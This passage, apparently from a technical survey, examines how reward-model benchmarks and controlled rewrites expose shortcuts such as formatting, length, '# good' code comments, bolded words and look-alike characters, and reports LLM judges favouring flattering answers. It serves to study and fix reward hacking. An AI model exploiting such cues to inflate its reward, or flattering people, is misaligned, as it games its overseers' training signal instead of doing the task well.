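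Many of the Chat pairs compare a strong language model's answer with a weak one's. In 100 of the 358, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen answer and Alpaca 7B, a small early open model, wrote the rejected one. GPT-4 Turbo's answers are generally better, but they probably also differ in length, layout and stock phrases. Of the 20 leading open reward models in 2024, 18 scored above 90% on Chat.

Chat Hard removes much of this help. In one group of 134 pairs, the rejected answer is well written but responds to a slightly different prompt. Starling-RM-34B, which scored 96.9% on Chat, got only 31.3% of these pairs right. That is far below the 50% expected from guessing, so something about the wrong answers must have earned them higher rewards, though accuracy can't show what it was.

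In the Safety section, the right answer is a refusal for 490 of the 740 prompts and a helpful reply for the other 250, which only sound dangerous. A reward model that always scored the refusal higher, perhaps because it opens with an apology, would get 66% accuracy.

The Reasoning section combines two different tests. Its code pairs often differ by only one or two tokens, so style can hardly help. Each of its 447 mathematics pairs sets a reference solution written by a person against a faulty solution written by a language model. These pairs count for half of the section's score, and a scorer that preferred human writing could do well on them without checking any mathematics. Razin and colleagues used these pairs, and the difference in authorship may partly explain why their explicit models did so much better on them after training on mathematics than after training on chat.

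### RewardBench 2

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a harder successor to RewardBench with 1,865 prompts, most of them from real users and not previously released. In five of its six domains, the reward model has to rank one correct answer above three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25%. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the original. The format alone could cause much of that drop, because a model that beats each wrong answer 90% of the time, independently, beats all three only 73% of the time.

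The sixth domain, Ties, comes closest to testing for token-level preferences. It uses prompts that have several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and the gap between the two groups should be larger than the spread among the correct answers. A model that strongly favored the word "green" would lose points even if it never scored a wrong answer above a correct one.

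The other domains still contain surface cues. *UNMASK* searched the benchmark's data for shortcuts and found that length and formatting predicted the labels in Focus, which tests whether an answer stays on topic, and that length predicted them in Ties. In Safety, virtually every answer that matched a pattern for apologetic refusals was a chosen one. This follows from the design, in which each Safety prompt has one answer that declines and three that comply. A scorer that always preferred refusals would get 66% on the original Safety section but could get close to 100% on this one.

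The search found no such cue in Precise Instruction Following, where one model writes all four answers to a prompt and a program checks whether each obeys an instruction such as "Answer without the letter u". The top reward model scored 66.3% there, against 98.4% on Focus and 96.7% on Safety. This gap is consistent with cues making a domain easier, but it may also arise because checking for a letter is an unusual task for a model that reads tokens. *UNMASK*'s results describe the data, so they don't show that any reward model uses these cues.

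Malik and colleagues scored answers from eight language models to 977 prompts and found that reward models tend to rank their own base model's answers somewhat higher than other reward models do. A benchmark whose chosen answers mostly came from one family of models would therefore favour reward models from that family. RewardBench 2 uses answers from 20 models to reduce this problem.

### RM-Bench: crossing correctness with style

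Instead of hoping that style will average out, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) varied it deliberately in *RM-Bench*. For most prompts, GPT-4o wrote both a correct and an incorrect answer. It then produced three versions of each: a concise one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullets. Comparing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine combinations:

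| | Wrong, concise | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct, concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Correct, detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Correct, detailed with Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

The correct answer has the fuller style in Easy comparisons, the wrong answer does in Hard ones, and the styles match in Normal ones. In the chat domain, Hard comparisons can pair concise correct answers, which average 40 tokens, with wrong answers in Markdown, which average 489.

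An example about Schrödinger's cat shows both kinds of failure. One reward model gave 4.48 to a correct answer that mentioned "quantum superposition". Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered the reward by only 0.01. Adding a clause about "the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics" to the wrong answer then raised its reward to 4.66.

The table below compares four reward models with a hypothetical scorer that responds only to style. The 2025 results come from *Skywork-Reward-V2*, which introduced a newer series of reward models.

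| Scorer | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always prefers the fuller style | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct (2024) | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B (2025) | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (2025) | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |

The first Skywork model had the highest average accuracy of the nearly 40 reward models that Liu and colleagues tested. It got three quarters of the Normal comparisons right, but fewer than half of the Hard ones, in which the wrong answer had the fuller style. Its Hard accuracy was only 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code.

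But a high Hard score doesn't prove that a model ignores style. SOLAR did better on Hard than on Easy, which suggests that it favours concise answers. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a paper on removing biases from reward models, produced a similar reversal by accident. Its uncorrected reward model scored 87.6, 70.0 and 42.0 on Easy, Normal and Hard. After a correction for length alone, the scores were 46.3, 66.7 and 72.0. Hard accuracy rose by 30 points, but the drop on Normal shows that the model became slightly worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones when their styles matched.

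The 2025 models improved more convincingly. The 8-billion-parameter version gained 23 points on Hard and 11 on Normal over the 2024 model, and its Easy score didn't fall. It still scores 22 points lower on Hard than on Easy, about half the 2024 model's gap of 42. Small differences between scores from different papers mean little here, because the two sources give Hard scores of 50.2 and 56.9 for the same older model, Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B.

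RM-Bench's controls aren't perfect either. Even when the styles match, the detailed wrong answers in the chat domain are about 16% longer than the correct ones, so a preference for length lowers Normal accuracy too. GPT-4o also inserted the errors in that domain on request. When Malik and colleagues built their factuality questions, they found that reward models had more trouble with naturally occurring errors than with requested ones. RM-Bench may therefore overstate how well reward models detect ordinary factual mistakes.

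Liu and colleagues also compared explicit and implicit reward models trained on the same data. The implicit models had higher average accuracy for all four training datasets, by 2 to 5 points. This advantage may come from a change of subject, since three of RM-Bench's four domains are mathematics, code and safety, while the training data was mostly general chat and online questions. Razin and colleagues also found that implicit models often did better after such a change. The result therefore need not contradict the finding that explicit models cope better with new wording.

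RM-Bench has not replaced the original RewardBench. *RightDiff* (2026), a method for training generative reward models, reports results on both.

### How well can a classifier do without the content?

An easier check, which works on any benchmark, is to train a simple classifier on features that carry almost no content, such as length, punctuation or the frequency of function words like "the" and "but", and measure how often it identifies the chosen answer in pairs it hasn't seen. If the classifier gets 65%, a reward model's score of 65% on the same pairs is no evidence that the model responds to anything beyond those features.

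Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran this check on *Personalized RewardBench*, which tests whether reward models prefer answers that suit a particular user. Gemini 3 Flash wrote both answers to each of 2,830 questions. The chosen answer had to cover a list of points that mattered to the user, and the rejected answer had to avoid them. One classifier used the frequencies of 150 function words. The other used five measures of style: token count, sentence count, average sentence length, variety of vocabulary and density of punctuation. Both averaged about 64% accuracy over the benchmark's three subject areas.

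In a second check, another language model paraphrased every answer. This changed the accuracy of six explicit reward models by −2.1 to +0.8 points, within the margin of error. Ma and colleagues conclude that the preference signal is semantic and that reward models don't rely on superficial cues.

The classifier results don't support such a strong conclusion. In the same analysis, the six reward models scored between 59.5% and 68.0% on the original answers, and three of them did worse than both classifiers. The same models have different scores in the paper's main results, where five of the six beat the classifiers by 2 to 7 points. The comparison also favors the classifiers somewhat, because they had trained on pairs from this benchmark. The reward models may therefore not be using style at all, but a score in the mid-60s isn't enough to establish that.

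The paraphrasing result is better evidence, at least against dependence on exact wording. But a paraphrase can keep an answer's length, layout and order of points, and Ma and colleagues don't report how well their classifiers do on the paraphrased answers. A stable average can also hide changes in individual pairs that cancel out. (Following one answer's score through an edit avoids this problem.)

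Neither classifier used content words. The chosen answers share more words with the users' lists than the rejected ones do, with an overlap score of 0.317 against 0.179 in arts and entertainment. Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that the difference lies in meaning, but the answers also differ in which tokens they contain. The reward models never saw the lists, but they could still favour words that often occur in practical advice. A classifier trained on all the words, ignoring their order, would show how well such vocabulary predicts which answer was chosen.

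### One reward model, three verdicts

The choice of test data can also change how accurate a reward model appears. ArmoRM, which ranked highest in the original RewardBench paper, computes 19 scores with labels such as "helpfulness", "safety" and "verbosity", then combines them with weights that depend on the prompt. An informal audit posted online in 2026 tested whether each of the 19 scores alone could predict which answer people preferred.

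Of the 19 components, only readability passed on 800 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences. On RewardBench, 17 passed. On HelpSteer2, an NVIDIA dataset in which people rate several qualities of each answer, all but readability passed. Which components someone would trust therefore depends on which dataset they test on.

The counts exaggerate the contrast. The stated requirement was 65% accuracy, so a component could beat chance and still fail. On HH-RLHF, "depth" failed at 61% and "truthfulness" at 60%, both too high to be luck with 800 pairs. The audit seems to have applied a looser standard on HelpSteer2, because the 18 passes there include components that scored between 58% and 64%.

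Some reversals are too large for this to explain. The verbosity component scored the chosen answer higher in only 39% of the HH-RLHF pairs. On HelpSteer2 pairs selected to differ mainly in verbosity, it scored the more verbose answer higher 95% of the time. The component measures verbosity well, and its low score on HH-RLHF suggests only that annotators often chose the less verbose answer.

The helpfulness component's 43% accuracy on HH-RLHF may have a similar explanation. Some of the dataset's judges chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The audit used the first 800 pairs in the file instead of a random sample, so most of them could be pairs judged on harmlessness. The preferred answer in those pairs is often a refusal, which a working measure of helpfulness should score low.

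### Does accuracy predict results in use?

Accuracy predicts the results of best-of-n selection fairly well. Malik and colleagues had a language model write 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests, including mathematics, coding and factual questions, and had each of 113 reward models pick one. A reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of its picks. The researchers used a fairly weak language model because stronger ones gave too many correct answers for the reward model's choice to matter much.

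This correlation compares reward models with one another, so it can't detect a bias that they all share. If every reward model gave the same bonus to bulleted lists, their ranking could stay the same while all of them picked too many lists. Most of the seven tests also have answers that a program can check, and style doesn't affect their scores.

The results of RLHF are harder to predict from benchmark accuracy. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models, using a standard RLHF algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Nine reward models with RewardBench 2 scores from about 50 to 69 all produced policies that scored around 60, so accuracy hardly mattered within that range. Three much less accurate reward models produced policies that scored 56.4, 54.2 and 38.0, so only the worst of them left its policy below the starting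 score.

Three reward models with even higher accuracy, between 69 and 73, produced policies that scored only 54.5 to 56.4. These reward models were built on Llama 3.1 Instruct, whereas the policy came from the Tülu family. The same three gave the best results of the 17 in best-of-n selection. A reward model with high accuracy can therefore work well for best-of-n selection but poorly for RLHF. Malik and colleagues saw the same pattern with the original RewardBench and RM-Bench.

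Earlier studies found weaker links between benchmark scores and results after RLHF. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after RLHF. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench scores and the performance of policies trained with PPO, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. But they used only four reward models, and neither correlation was statistically significant. They also used Hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but Normal accuracy for code, which could affect the result.

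The benchmark from Ma and colleagues had rank correlations of only 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results, although they describe it as a faithful predictor of how a reward model will steer a policy. With six reward models, correlations of that size could easily arise by chance. The least accurate of the six, a model with 1.8 billion parameters, ranked second for both best-of-n and PPO.

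Liu and colleagues measured how much each of the four policies' scores on a chat test fell once the scoring corrected for length and Markdown. Scores fell less for policies trained with reward models that did better on RM-Bench's Hard chat comparisons. This is what one would expect if a policy learns its reward model's stylistic preferences, although four policies are too few to be sure.

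## Controlled rewrites: changing the wording or the meaning of an answer

Reward model benchmarks compare pairs of answers that usually differ in many ways at once. If researchers instead edit one answer and score it again, they know what changed, so a shift in the reward has fewer possible causes. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning tests whether the reward is invariant to wording, while changing the meaning but keeping most of the wording tests whether it is sensitive to meaning. Such edits are hard to make because few change only one thing.

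### Edits that should not change a ranking

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 transformations to the pairs in the original RewardBench. Some follow a fixed template, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of a text. Others imitate everyday noise such as typing errors, or use a language model to paraphrase the text. The rest apply only to code, mathematics or safety prompts. The paper tested ten top-ranked reward models from December 2024, seven explicit and three generative.

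They mostly looked at rankings instead of raw rewards. Putting an answer inside 20 quotation marks keeps its meaning but makes it look worse, so a lower reward could be fair. But if both answers get the marks, the better one should still rank higher. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of three of the models before and after eight of the transformations.

| Change | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (explicit) | InternLM2-20B-Reward (explicit) | Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B (generative) |
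|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks around prompt and answers | 91 → 92 | 92 → 91 | 95 → 95 |
| Neighbouring-key typos in 30% of words | 91 → 87 | 88 → 82 | 92 → 90 |
| Paraphrase of prompt and answers | 91 → 75 | 88 → 80 | 92 → 82 |
| Look-alike characters, such as a Cyrillic "e" | 90 → 59 | 88 → 53 | 92 → 59 |
| Final-answer formats swapped (mathematics) | 95 → 73 | 94 → 95 | 97 → 83 |
| "# bad" after each line of both programs | 93 → 93 | 96 → 94 | 99 → 99 |
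| "# bad" in the right program, "# good" in the wrong one | 93 → 22 | 96 → 56 | 99 → 42 |
| The other program pasted after each program | 93 → 15 | 96 → 39 | 99 → 49 |

These failures have different causes. Look-alike characters seem unchanged to a human reader, but they replace familiar tokens with rare ones. Accuracy then falls close to 50%, which is a serious weakness but not evidence of a shortcut, since we would expect the same result if the reward model could no longer process the text.

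Swapping answer formats exposes a token-level cue. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, every correct solution puts its final answer in a LaTeX box, and every wrong one gives it under the heading "# Answer". Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats and left the reasoning unchanged. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model's accuracy fell by 22 points to 73%, so it relied partly on the format. Across the models they tested, rewards tended to fall for the correct solutions and rise for the wrong ones. InternLM2's accuracy did not fall, so a model can do well on these pairs without the cue.

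The results for code comments are harder to interpret. Adding "# bad" to both programs made almost no difference, but giving them opposite comments lowered the Skywork model's accuracy to 22%. The model may have learned that the token "good" goes with good answers, or it may have treated the comment as a credible claim about the code, and a policy could exploit either behavior.

In the last row, each answer contains both programs, in opposite orders. Every program ends by returning a result, so the second one never runs and only the first counts. The two answers contain nearly the same tokens, so a simple count of words or symbols could not separate them. The Skywork model's 15% accuracy means it usually favoured the answer with the correct program at the end. Explicit reward models usually compute their score at the last token, which might make late text count for more. The generative model's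 accuracy fell only to chance.

These three models dropped 8 to 16 points under paraphrasing, compared with the 6 to 7 that Razin and colleagues found. Unlike Razin and colleagues, Wu and colleagues also paraphrased the prompt. They told Llama-3-70B to rewrite the text while keeping its style, but checked only a small sample by hand.

The explicit reward model with the highest accuracy on the original pairs no longer ranked first under 18 of the 28 transformations, so a ranking of reward models can depend on superficial details of the test. Some transformations barely affected accuracy but still changed the raw rewards a lot, which could make RLHF less stable.

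Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to score paraphrases alike. For an answer $y$ with a human rating $s$ and a paraphrase $\tilde{y}$, they minimised

$$(r(x,y) - s)^2 + \alpha\,(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde{y}))^2$$

with $\alpha = 10$. On RewardBench's Chat Hard section, this cut the average loss of accuracy under transformation from 16.6 points to 8.7. Part of the improvement came from a lower starting point, since accuracy on the unedited pairs fell from 70.6% to 66.4%. On the transformed pairs it rose from 54.1% to 57.7%. Oddly, the loss from paraphrasing itself hardly changed there (6.6 and 6.4 points), so the gain came from kinds of edits that the model had not trained on.

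The new reward model also seemed more useful in practice. When it and an ordinary one each picked the best of 64 answers, or picked answers for further training, a language model judge preferred the new model's results in up to 59% of comparisons. However, the judge, Llama-3-70B, had also written the training paraphrases.

### RATE: rewriting an answer twice

A language model asked to change one feature of a text often changes others too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, demonstrated this with film reviews. They took reviews that started with a vowel, added typos to 30% of the words, then asked GPT-4o to make the reviews start with a consonant and change nothing else. GPT-4o also fixed the typos. The reward for one review rose from −7.6 to −5.6, so starting with a vowel seemed to have lowered it by 2 points.

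The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite the new version to start with a vowel again. Its reward stayed at −5.6. Both rewrites were free of typos, and comparing them gives an effect of zero, as expected for the first letter of a review.

RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators) makes this comparison for every answer in a dataset. Write $\mathrm{Re}(y, 1)$ for a rewrite of $y$ that has the feature and $\mathrm{Re}(y, 0)$ for one that lacks it. If the original lacks the feature, the estimated effect is

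$$r(x, \mathrm{Re}(y,1)) - r(x, \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,1),0))$$

and if the original has it, the estimate is

$$r(x, \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)) - r(x, \mathrm{Re}(y,0))$$

The average over all answers estimates the average treatment effect, which is the expected change in reward from adding the feature and changing nothing else.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reward model adds 0.3 for a bulleted list and subtracts 0.5 for untidy writing, and that the rewriter always tidies the text. Answer A is untidy prose. Answer B is a tidy list with slightly better content, worth another 0.2.

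| | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Effect of the list, one rewrite | Effect of the list, two rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 (prose) | 1.8 (list) | 1.5 (prose) | 1.8 − 1.0 = 0.8 | 1.8 − 1.5 = 0.3 |
| B | 2.0 (list) | 1.7 (prose) | 2.0 (list) | 2.0 − 1.7 = 0.3 | 2.0 − 1.7 = 0.3 |

Comparing the two original answers gives the list an effect of 1.0, because they also differ in tidiness and content. Rewriting each answer once removes the difference in content but gives an average effect of 0.55, because rewriting also tidied A. Rewriting each answer twice gives the correct effect of 0.3 for both.

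Reber and colleagues prove that the method works on average under two assumptions. The first is that the rewriter's side effects do not depend on whether it adds or removes the feature. The second is that the reward is a sum, $a(w, z) + b(\xi)$, where $w$ is the feature, $z$ is everything rewriting leaves unchanged, and $\xi$ is everything else rewriting changes. The difference in reward between the two rewrites is then $a(1,z) - a(0,z)$ plus a difference between two values of $b$, which cancel on average because they have the same mean.

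The first assumption is less plausible for length, because a rewriter may add detail when told to lengthen an answer and remove detail when told to shorten it. Even so, RATE's estimates of the effect of length were much smaller than those from a simple comparison of long and short answers. Reber and colleagues suggest that reward models' well-known preference for long answers may be mostly an artefact of such comparisons.

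The RATE paper prints eight randomly chosen examples from a dataset of online questions, with scores from ArmoRM. With a single rewrite, the longer version scores higher in all eight, by 0.019 on average. With two rewrites, it scores higher in only five, by 0.002 on average. One of the short originals doesn't capitalize the start of its sentences, and GPT-4o corrected this while lengthening it. Shortening can also delete facts that a later request for more length won't bring back. RATE's figure for length therefore measures the effect of the material a language model adds when told to write more, which may be closer to padding than to the extra substance in a person's long answer.

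### Where reward models and people disagree

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) uses double rewrites to compare reward models with people on five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 questions, rewrote each answer to amplify the feature, and then rewrote it again to reverse the change. In the paper's jargon example, a plain sentence about exercise and blood pressure becomes one about "hemodynamic homeostasis".

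Three people judged each pair of rewrites, and the majority decided. Paid online workers judged the pairs for four of the features. The paper's authors judged the pairs for vagueness, because those questions were about research on language processing. The four reward models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters and were all trained on the same preference dataset, released by Skywork.

The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases on average. They disagreed in over 50% of cases for jargon and vagueness, about 40% for sycophancy, and about 15% for list structure.

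The low figure for lists is weak evidence that the models can tell when a list helps. The models scored the structured version higher 89.5% of the time, and people preferred it about as often. Two judges who each picked the list at that rate, regardless of the question, would disagree only 19% of the time.

The models chose the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, and people chose it 20.9% of the time. The models therefore had no overall preference for jargon but lacked people's dislike of it. The models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people. The models' preference for longer text was fairly weak, which fits RATE's small estimates.

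Like accuracy, these percentages don't reflect the size of the gap between two rewards. The two versions are supposed to be equal in other respects, so even a tiny bonus for lists could decide every pair. The 89.5% therefore doesn't measure how strongly a list affects the reward.

The human labels are also noisy. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement score that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3. Three people choosing at random between two answers would average 75%. With ties and three-way splits excluded, the human judges scored 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy. Even an excellent reward model would often disagree with the majority on those features.

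Agreement was highest for vagueness, at 85.7%, but those judges knew what the study was about. Another problem is that, in the published example, the specific answer is continuous prose while the vague one is a series of points with headings. Reward models that favor structure could score the vague answer higher for that reason.

The list pairs may also be flawed. The appendix gives the same instruction for removing list structure as for removing flattery. This is probably a copying error in the paper, but if GPT-4o received that instruction, the two versions may not have differed in structure as intended.

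The study also tested the language models Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges. They chose the flattering version about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The four reward models were much closer to people on this feature.

### Imbalances in the training data, and retraining

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data to find out where the preferences came from. When only one answer in a pair was structured as a list, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%. The structured answers may also have been better in other ways.

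The researchers also calculated how strongly each feature correlated with preferences on the rewritten pairs. The average correlation was −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices, so on average people slightly disfavoured these features and the models favoured them. The researchers describe the features as nearly three times more predictive of the models' preferences than of people's. That is true of the sizes of the correlations, but it wrongly suggests that the models exaggerate a human preference. The averages also combine features that people liked, such as lists, with ones they disliked, such as jargon.

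The researchers then retrained the models on new counterfactual pairs. They started with training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, then used GPT-4o to add the feature to the rejected answer and left the chosen answer unchanged. They made 500 to 1,000 such pairs for each feature, in some cases adding examples from ordinary conversations. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and RewardBench scores hardly changed. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

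| Feature | How often the model prefers the amplified version | Disagreement with people (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| List structure | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

Results clearly improved only for vagueness and jargon. The new pairs always put the feature in the rejected answer, so they train a reward model to penalise the feature rather than ignore it. This helps if the model's scores favoured the feature more than people did. For lists, the models matched people's preferences before retraining and appear to match them less closely afterwards.

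The experiment shows that fairly few pairs can change how a reward model responds to a feature. This makes the original imbalance a plausible cause of the bias, but a direct test would train one model on the original data and another on a version with the imbalance removed. (*DynaCF* (2026) uses restyled answers in a different way, to measure during training how much each preference depends on surface cues.)

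### Edits that should change the score

Most of the edits so far tested invariance. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested changes that should affect the score, using solutions to mathematics problems. Their reward models had learned to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. They included process reward models, which score each step, and outcome reward models, which score the whole solution.

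Xu and colleagues sampled 32 solutions to each problem, altered the reward model's input, and measured the absolute change in the reward. Deleting the problem statement usually had the smallest effect. Replacing the numbers in the problem with random ones had a much larger effect, especially on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Deleting all the reasoning and leaving only the final answer also had a much larger effect. Pairing each solution with the wrong problem had a moderate effect. They conclude that the reward depends on whether a solution is coherent and depends little on the problem it is supposed to solve.

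They also tested best-of-n selection. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved across four mathematics benchmarks. In the first setup, a process reward model with 1.5 billion parameters chose among 16 solutions from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. In the second, an outcome reward model with 8 billion parameters chose among 8 solutions from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

| What the reward model receives | Qwen solutions | Llama solutions |
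|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no selection) | 64.4 | 24.8 |
| Problem and full solution | 66.5 | 35.2 |
| Solution only | 66.1 | 32.2 |
| Solution with the wrong problem | 65.4 | 24.0 |
| Problem and first half of solution | 64.6 | 32.6 |

In the Qwen column, deleting the problem removes only 0.4 points, which seems to support their conclusion, but selection had added just 2.1 points, so there was little gain to lose. In the Llama column, deleting the problem removes 3.0 of the 10.4 points gained. Supplying the wrong problem removes the whole gain and a little more, which could not happen if the reward model ignored the problem.

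Deleting the problem can reasonably affect a reward model's scores less than replacing it with the wrong one. Worked solutions often restate the numbers and the goal, so a human marker without the question paper could still catch many errors in the arithmetic or logic. If the marker had the wrong question paper, every solution would look wrong. When the problem is missing, checking coherence is a sensible use of the available evidence. Coherence isn't a token-level cue, since a coherent argument stays coherent when reworded.

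It becomes a shortcut when a solution misreads the problem and then makes no further mistakes. Good markers should detect the misreading, but only if they can see the problem. Such misreadings may explain part of the 3-point loss in the Llama column, as a 1-billion-parameter model probably misreads problems more often than a larger one trained for mathematics. Xu and colleagues did not separate solutions by type of error, so their results can't confirm this explanation.

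Changing the numbers in the problem comes closest to a clean sensitivity test, because the edit is small and usually makes a correct solution wrong. The large changes in reward suggest that the reward models compare the solution with the problem. However, the researchers recorded the size of each change but not its direction, so the results don't show whether the rewards of correct solutions fell as they should.

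A reward model's scores could also change under these edits just because of whether the same numerals appear in the problem and the solution. This token-level shortcut would look like use of the problem's content. One could test for it by changing a number in the problem and in the solution's first line but leaving the later calculation alone, so that the numerals match at the start but the answer is wrong.

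For ordinary chat, *RMGAP* changes the prompt and keeps the answers fixed. Each question has four answers in different styles and four prompts, each asking for one of those styles. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt requests a precise legal definition and another an explanation for teenagers at a community workshop. A reward model that always favors long or formal answers could not choose the right answer for all four prompts. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B averaged 70.0, about five points more than the 2024 Skywork model, so newer reward models use the prompt somewhat better but still often choose an answer that doesn't fit it.

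### Edits that reverse a preference

The studies above choose a feature first and then measure its effect. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from a reward model's preference between two answers and searches for edits that reverse it. For each of 15 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and harmlessness, GPT-4o found the relevant words and edited around them to make the preferred answer worse or the other answer better. An edit that reverses the preference is a counterfactual explanation, and one that leaves it unchanged is a semifactual.

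The method passed one check. Of three small reward models, the only one trained on a harmlessness dataset was the most sensitive, on that dataset, to edits that made a good answer harmful. But in a conversation about betting on dog fights, the same model unexpectedly gave the better answer a higher reward after GPT-4o added disrespectful language or false information. Jiang and colleagues found a similar preference for disrespectful versions in two reward models with 8 billion parameters.

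But explanations of this type are often unreliable. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested them in both directions. If a reward model prefers an answer because it gives an example, adding an example to the other answer should raise that answer's reward, and removing the example from the preferred answer should lower its reward. Across three reward models, contrastive explanations passed both tests only 19 to 23% of the time. Explanations that GPT-4o wrote when simply asked passed 35 to 38% of the time.

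He and colleagues then trained a language model to write explanations, using the results of such edits as feedback, and raised the rate to between 38 and 48%. When an explanation fails, the test does not show whether the explanation was wrong or the editor had changed something else.

### When the editor changes too much

In two examples that Reber and colleagues print, GPT-4o changed the content of an answer along with its tone. The first answer apologised and asked what the user meant by "task rabbit". Told to make the tone more positive, GPT-4o wrote a confident explanation of the Task Rabbit service, and the reward rose from 0.077 to 0.108. In the second example, it made a description of a criminal justice degree more negative by listing what the degree is *unable* to do, and the reward fell from 0.107 to 0.039. Neither change in reward can be attributed to tone alone.

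Rewriting an answer twice does not remove unintended changes in content, because those changes depend on the direction of the edit. Larger samples don't help either if the same error recurs. People would have to read the rewrites and discard the bad ones, but an edit can also affect the reward in ways they would miss.

A double rewrite also replaces both answers with GPT-4o's prose, so the results apply to GPT-4o's writing, and the reward model may treat a person's writing differently. This matters less for RLHF and best-of-n selection, where the reward model scores machine-written answers, but the policy's writing may be quite unlike GPT-4o's.

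Simple programs can make some edits without these problems. For example, a program can swap the format of a final answer, or add a comment to each line of code, and leave every other token in place. This works only for cues that one can specify exactly, so a program cannot use search and replace to make an answer vaguer or less flattering.

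## Scoring isolated words and empty phrases

It is hard to change only one thing in an ordinary answer. A one-word answer has no layout or argument to change by accident, and a vocabulary is small enough for a reward model to score every token in it. Some researchers have also tested answers with no content, such as a colon or the word "Solution".

### Every token as an answer

Christian and colleagues had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters and ranked high on RewardBench. Four were built on Gemma 2 and six on Llama 3. With this method, called exhaustive token search, researchers don't have to guess beforehand which words a reward model favours.

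In all ten models, most tokens got low rewards and a few got much higher ones, as one would hope, since most tokens are bad answers. But the models disagreed about which tokens belonged at the top and bottom. Two of them came from the same developer, who had trained them on the same preference data:

| | GRM-Gemma2-2B | GRM-Llama3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Among the highest | love, felicity, sonder, wonder, hope | freedom, love, life, connection, imagination |
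| Among the lowest | words for violence, slurs, "ransomware", "pathologist" | fragments of code, "jihadists", "homosexuals" |

Christian and colleagues attribute the Gemma model's lowest scores to training for harmlessness, and the Llama model's to training for helpfulness. But if both models were trained on the same data, the difference must come from something else, such as the base model.

A few tokens scored well as answers both to what the greatest thing ever is and to what the worst is. "Depends" could answer either question, but "sonder" is a strange choice for the worst thing ever, so its reward there looks more like a bonus for the word itself.

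The researchers also used an optimisation method to search for strings of two or three tokens that score highly in the Gemma model. As an answer to what the greatest thing ever is, "LOVE" scored 4.56 alone and 9.05 with a pair of asterisks on each side, the Markdown code for bold type. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 4.5 would mean that about 99% of judges prefer the version with asterisks. This is a much clearer token-level shortcut than anything in the single-word rankings, because the asterisks don't change the answer's meaning.

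### Names of groups of people

In the Llama model above, "homosexuals" had the second-lowest reward of all tokens, −11.31. The average token got −6.78, and "freedom" got 3.36. In the Gemma model, "blacks" was among the 22 lowest tokens, along with "murderers" and "Hitler". Christian and colleagues suggest that the names of minority groups occur disproportionately in unsafe or rejected answers in the training data, so that reward models learn to penalise the names themselves. This is plausible, but they did not check it against the training data. Programs that detect hate speech make a similar mistake when they flag harmless sentences containing the word "Muslim".

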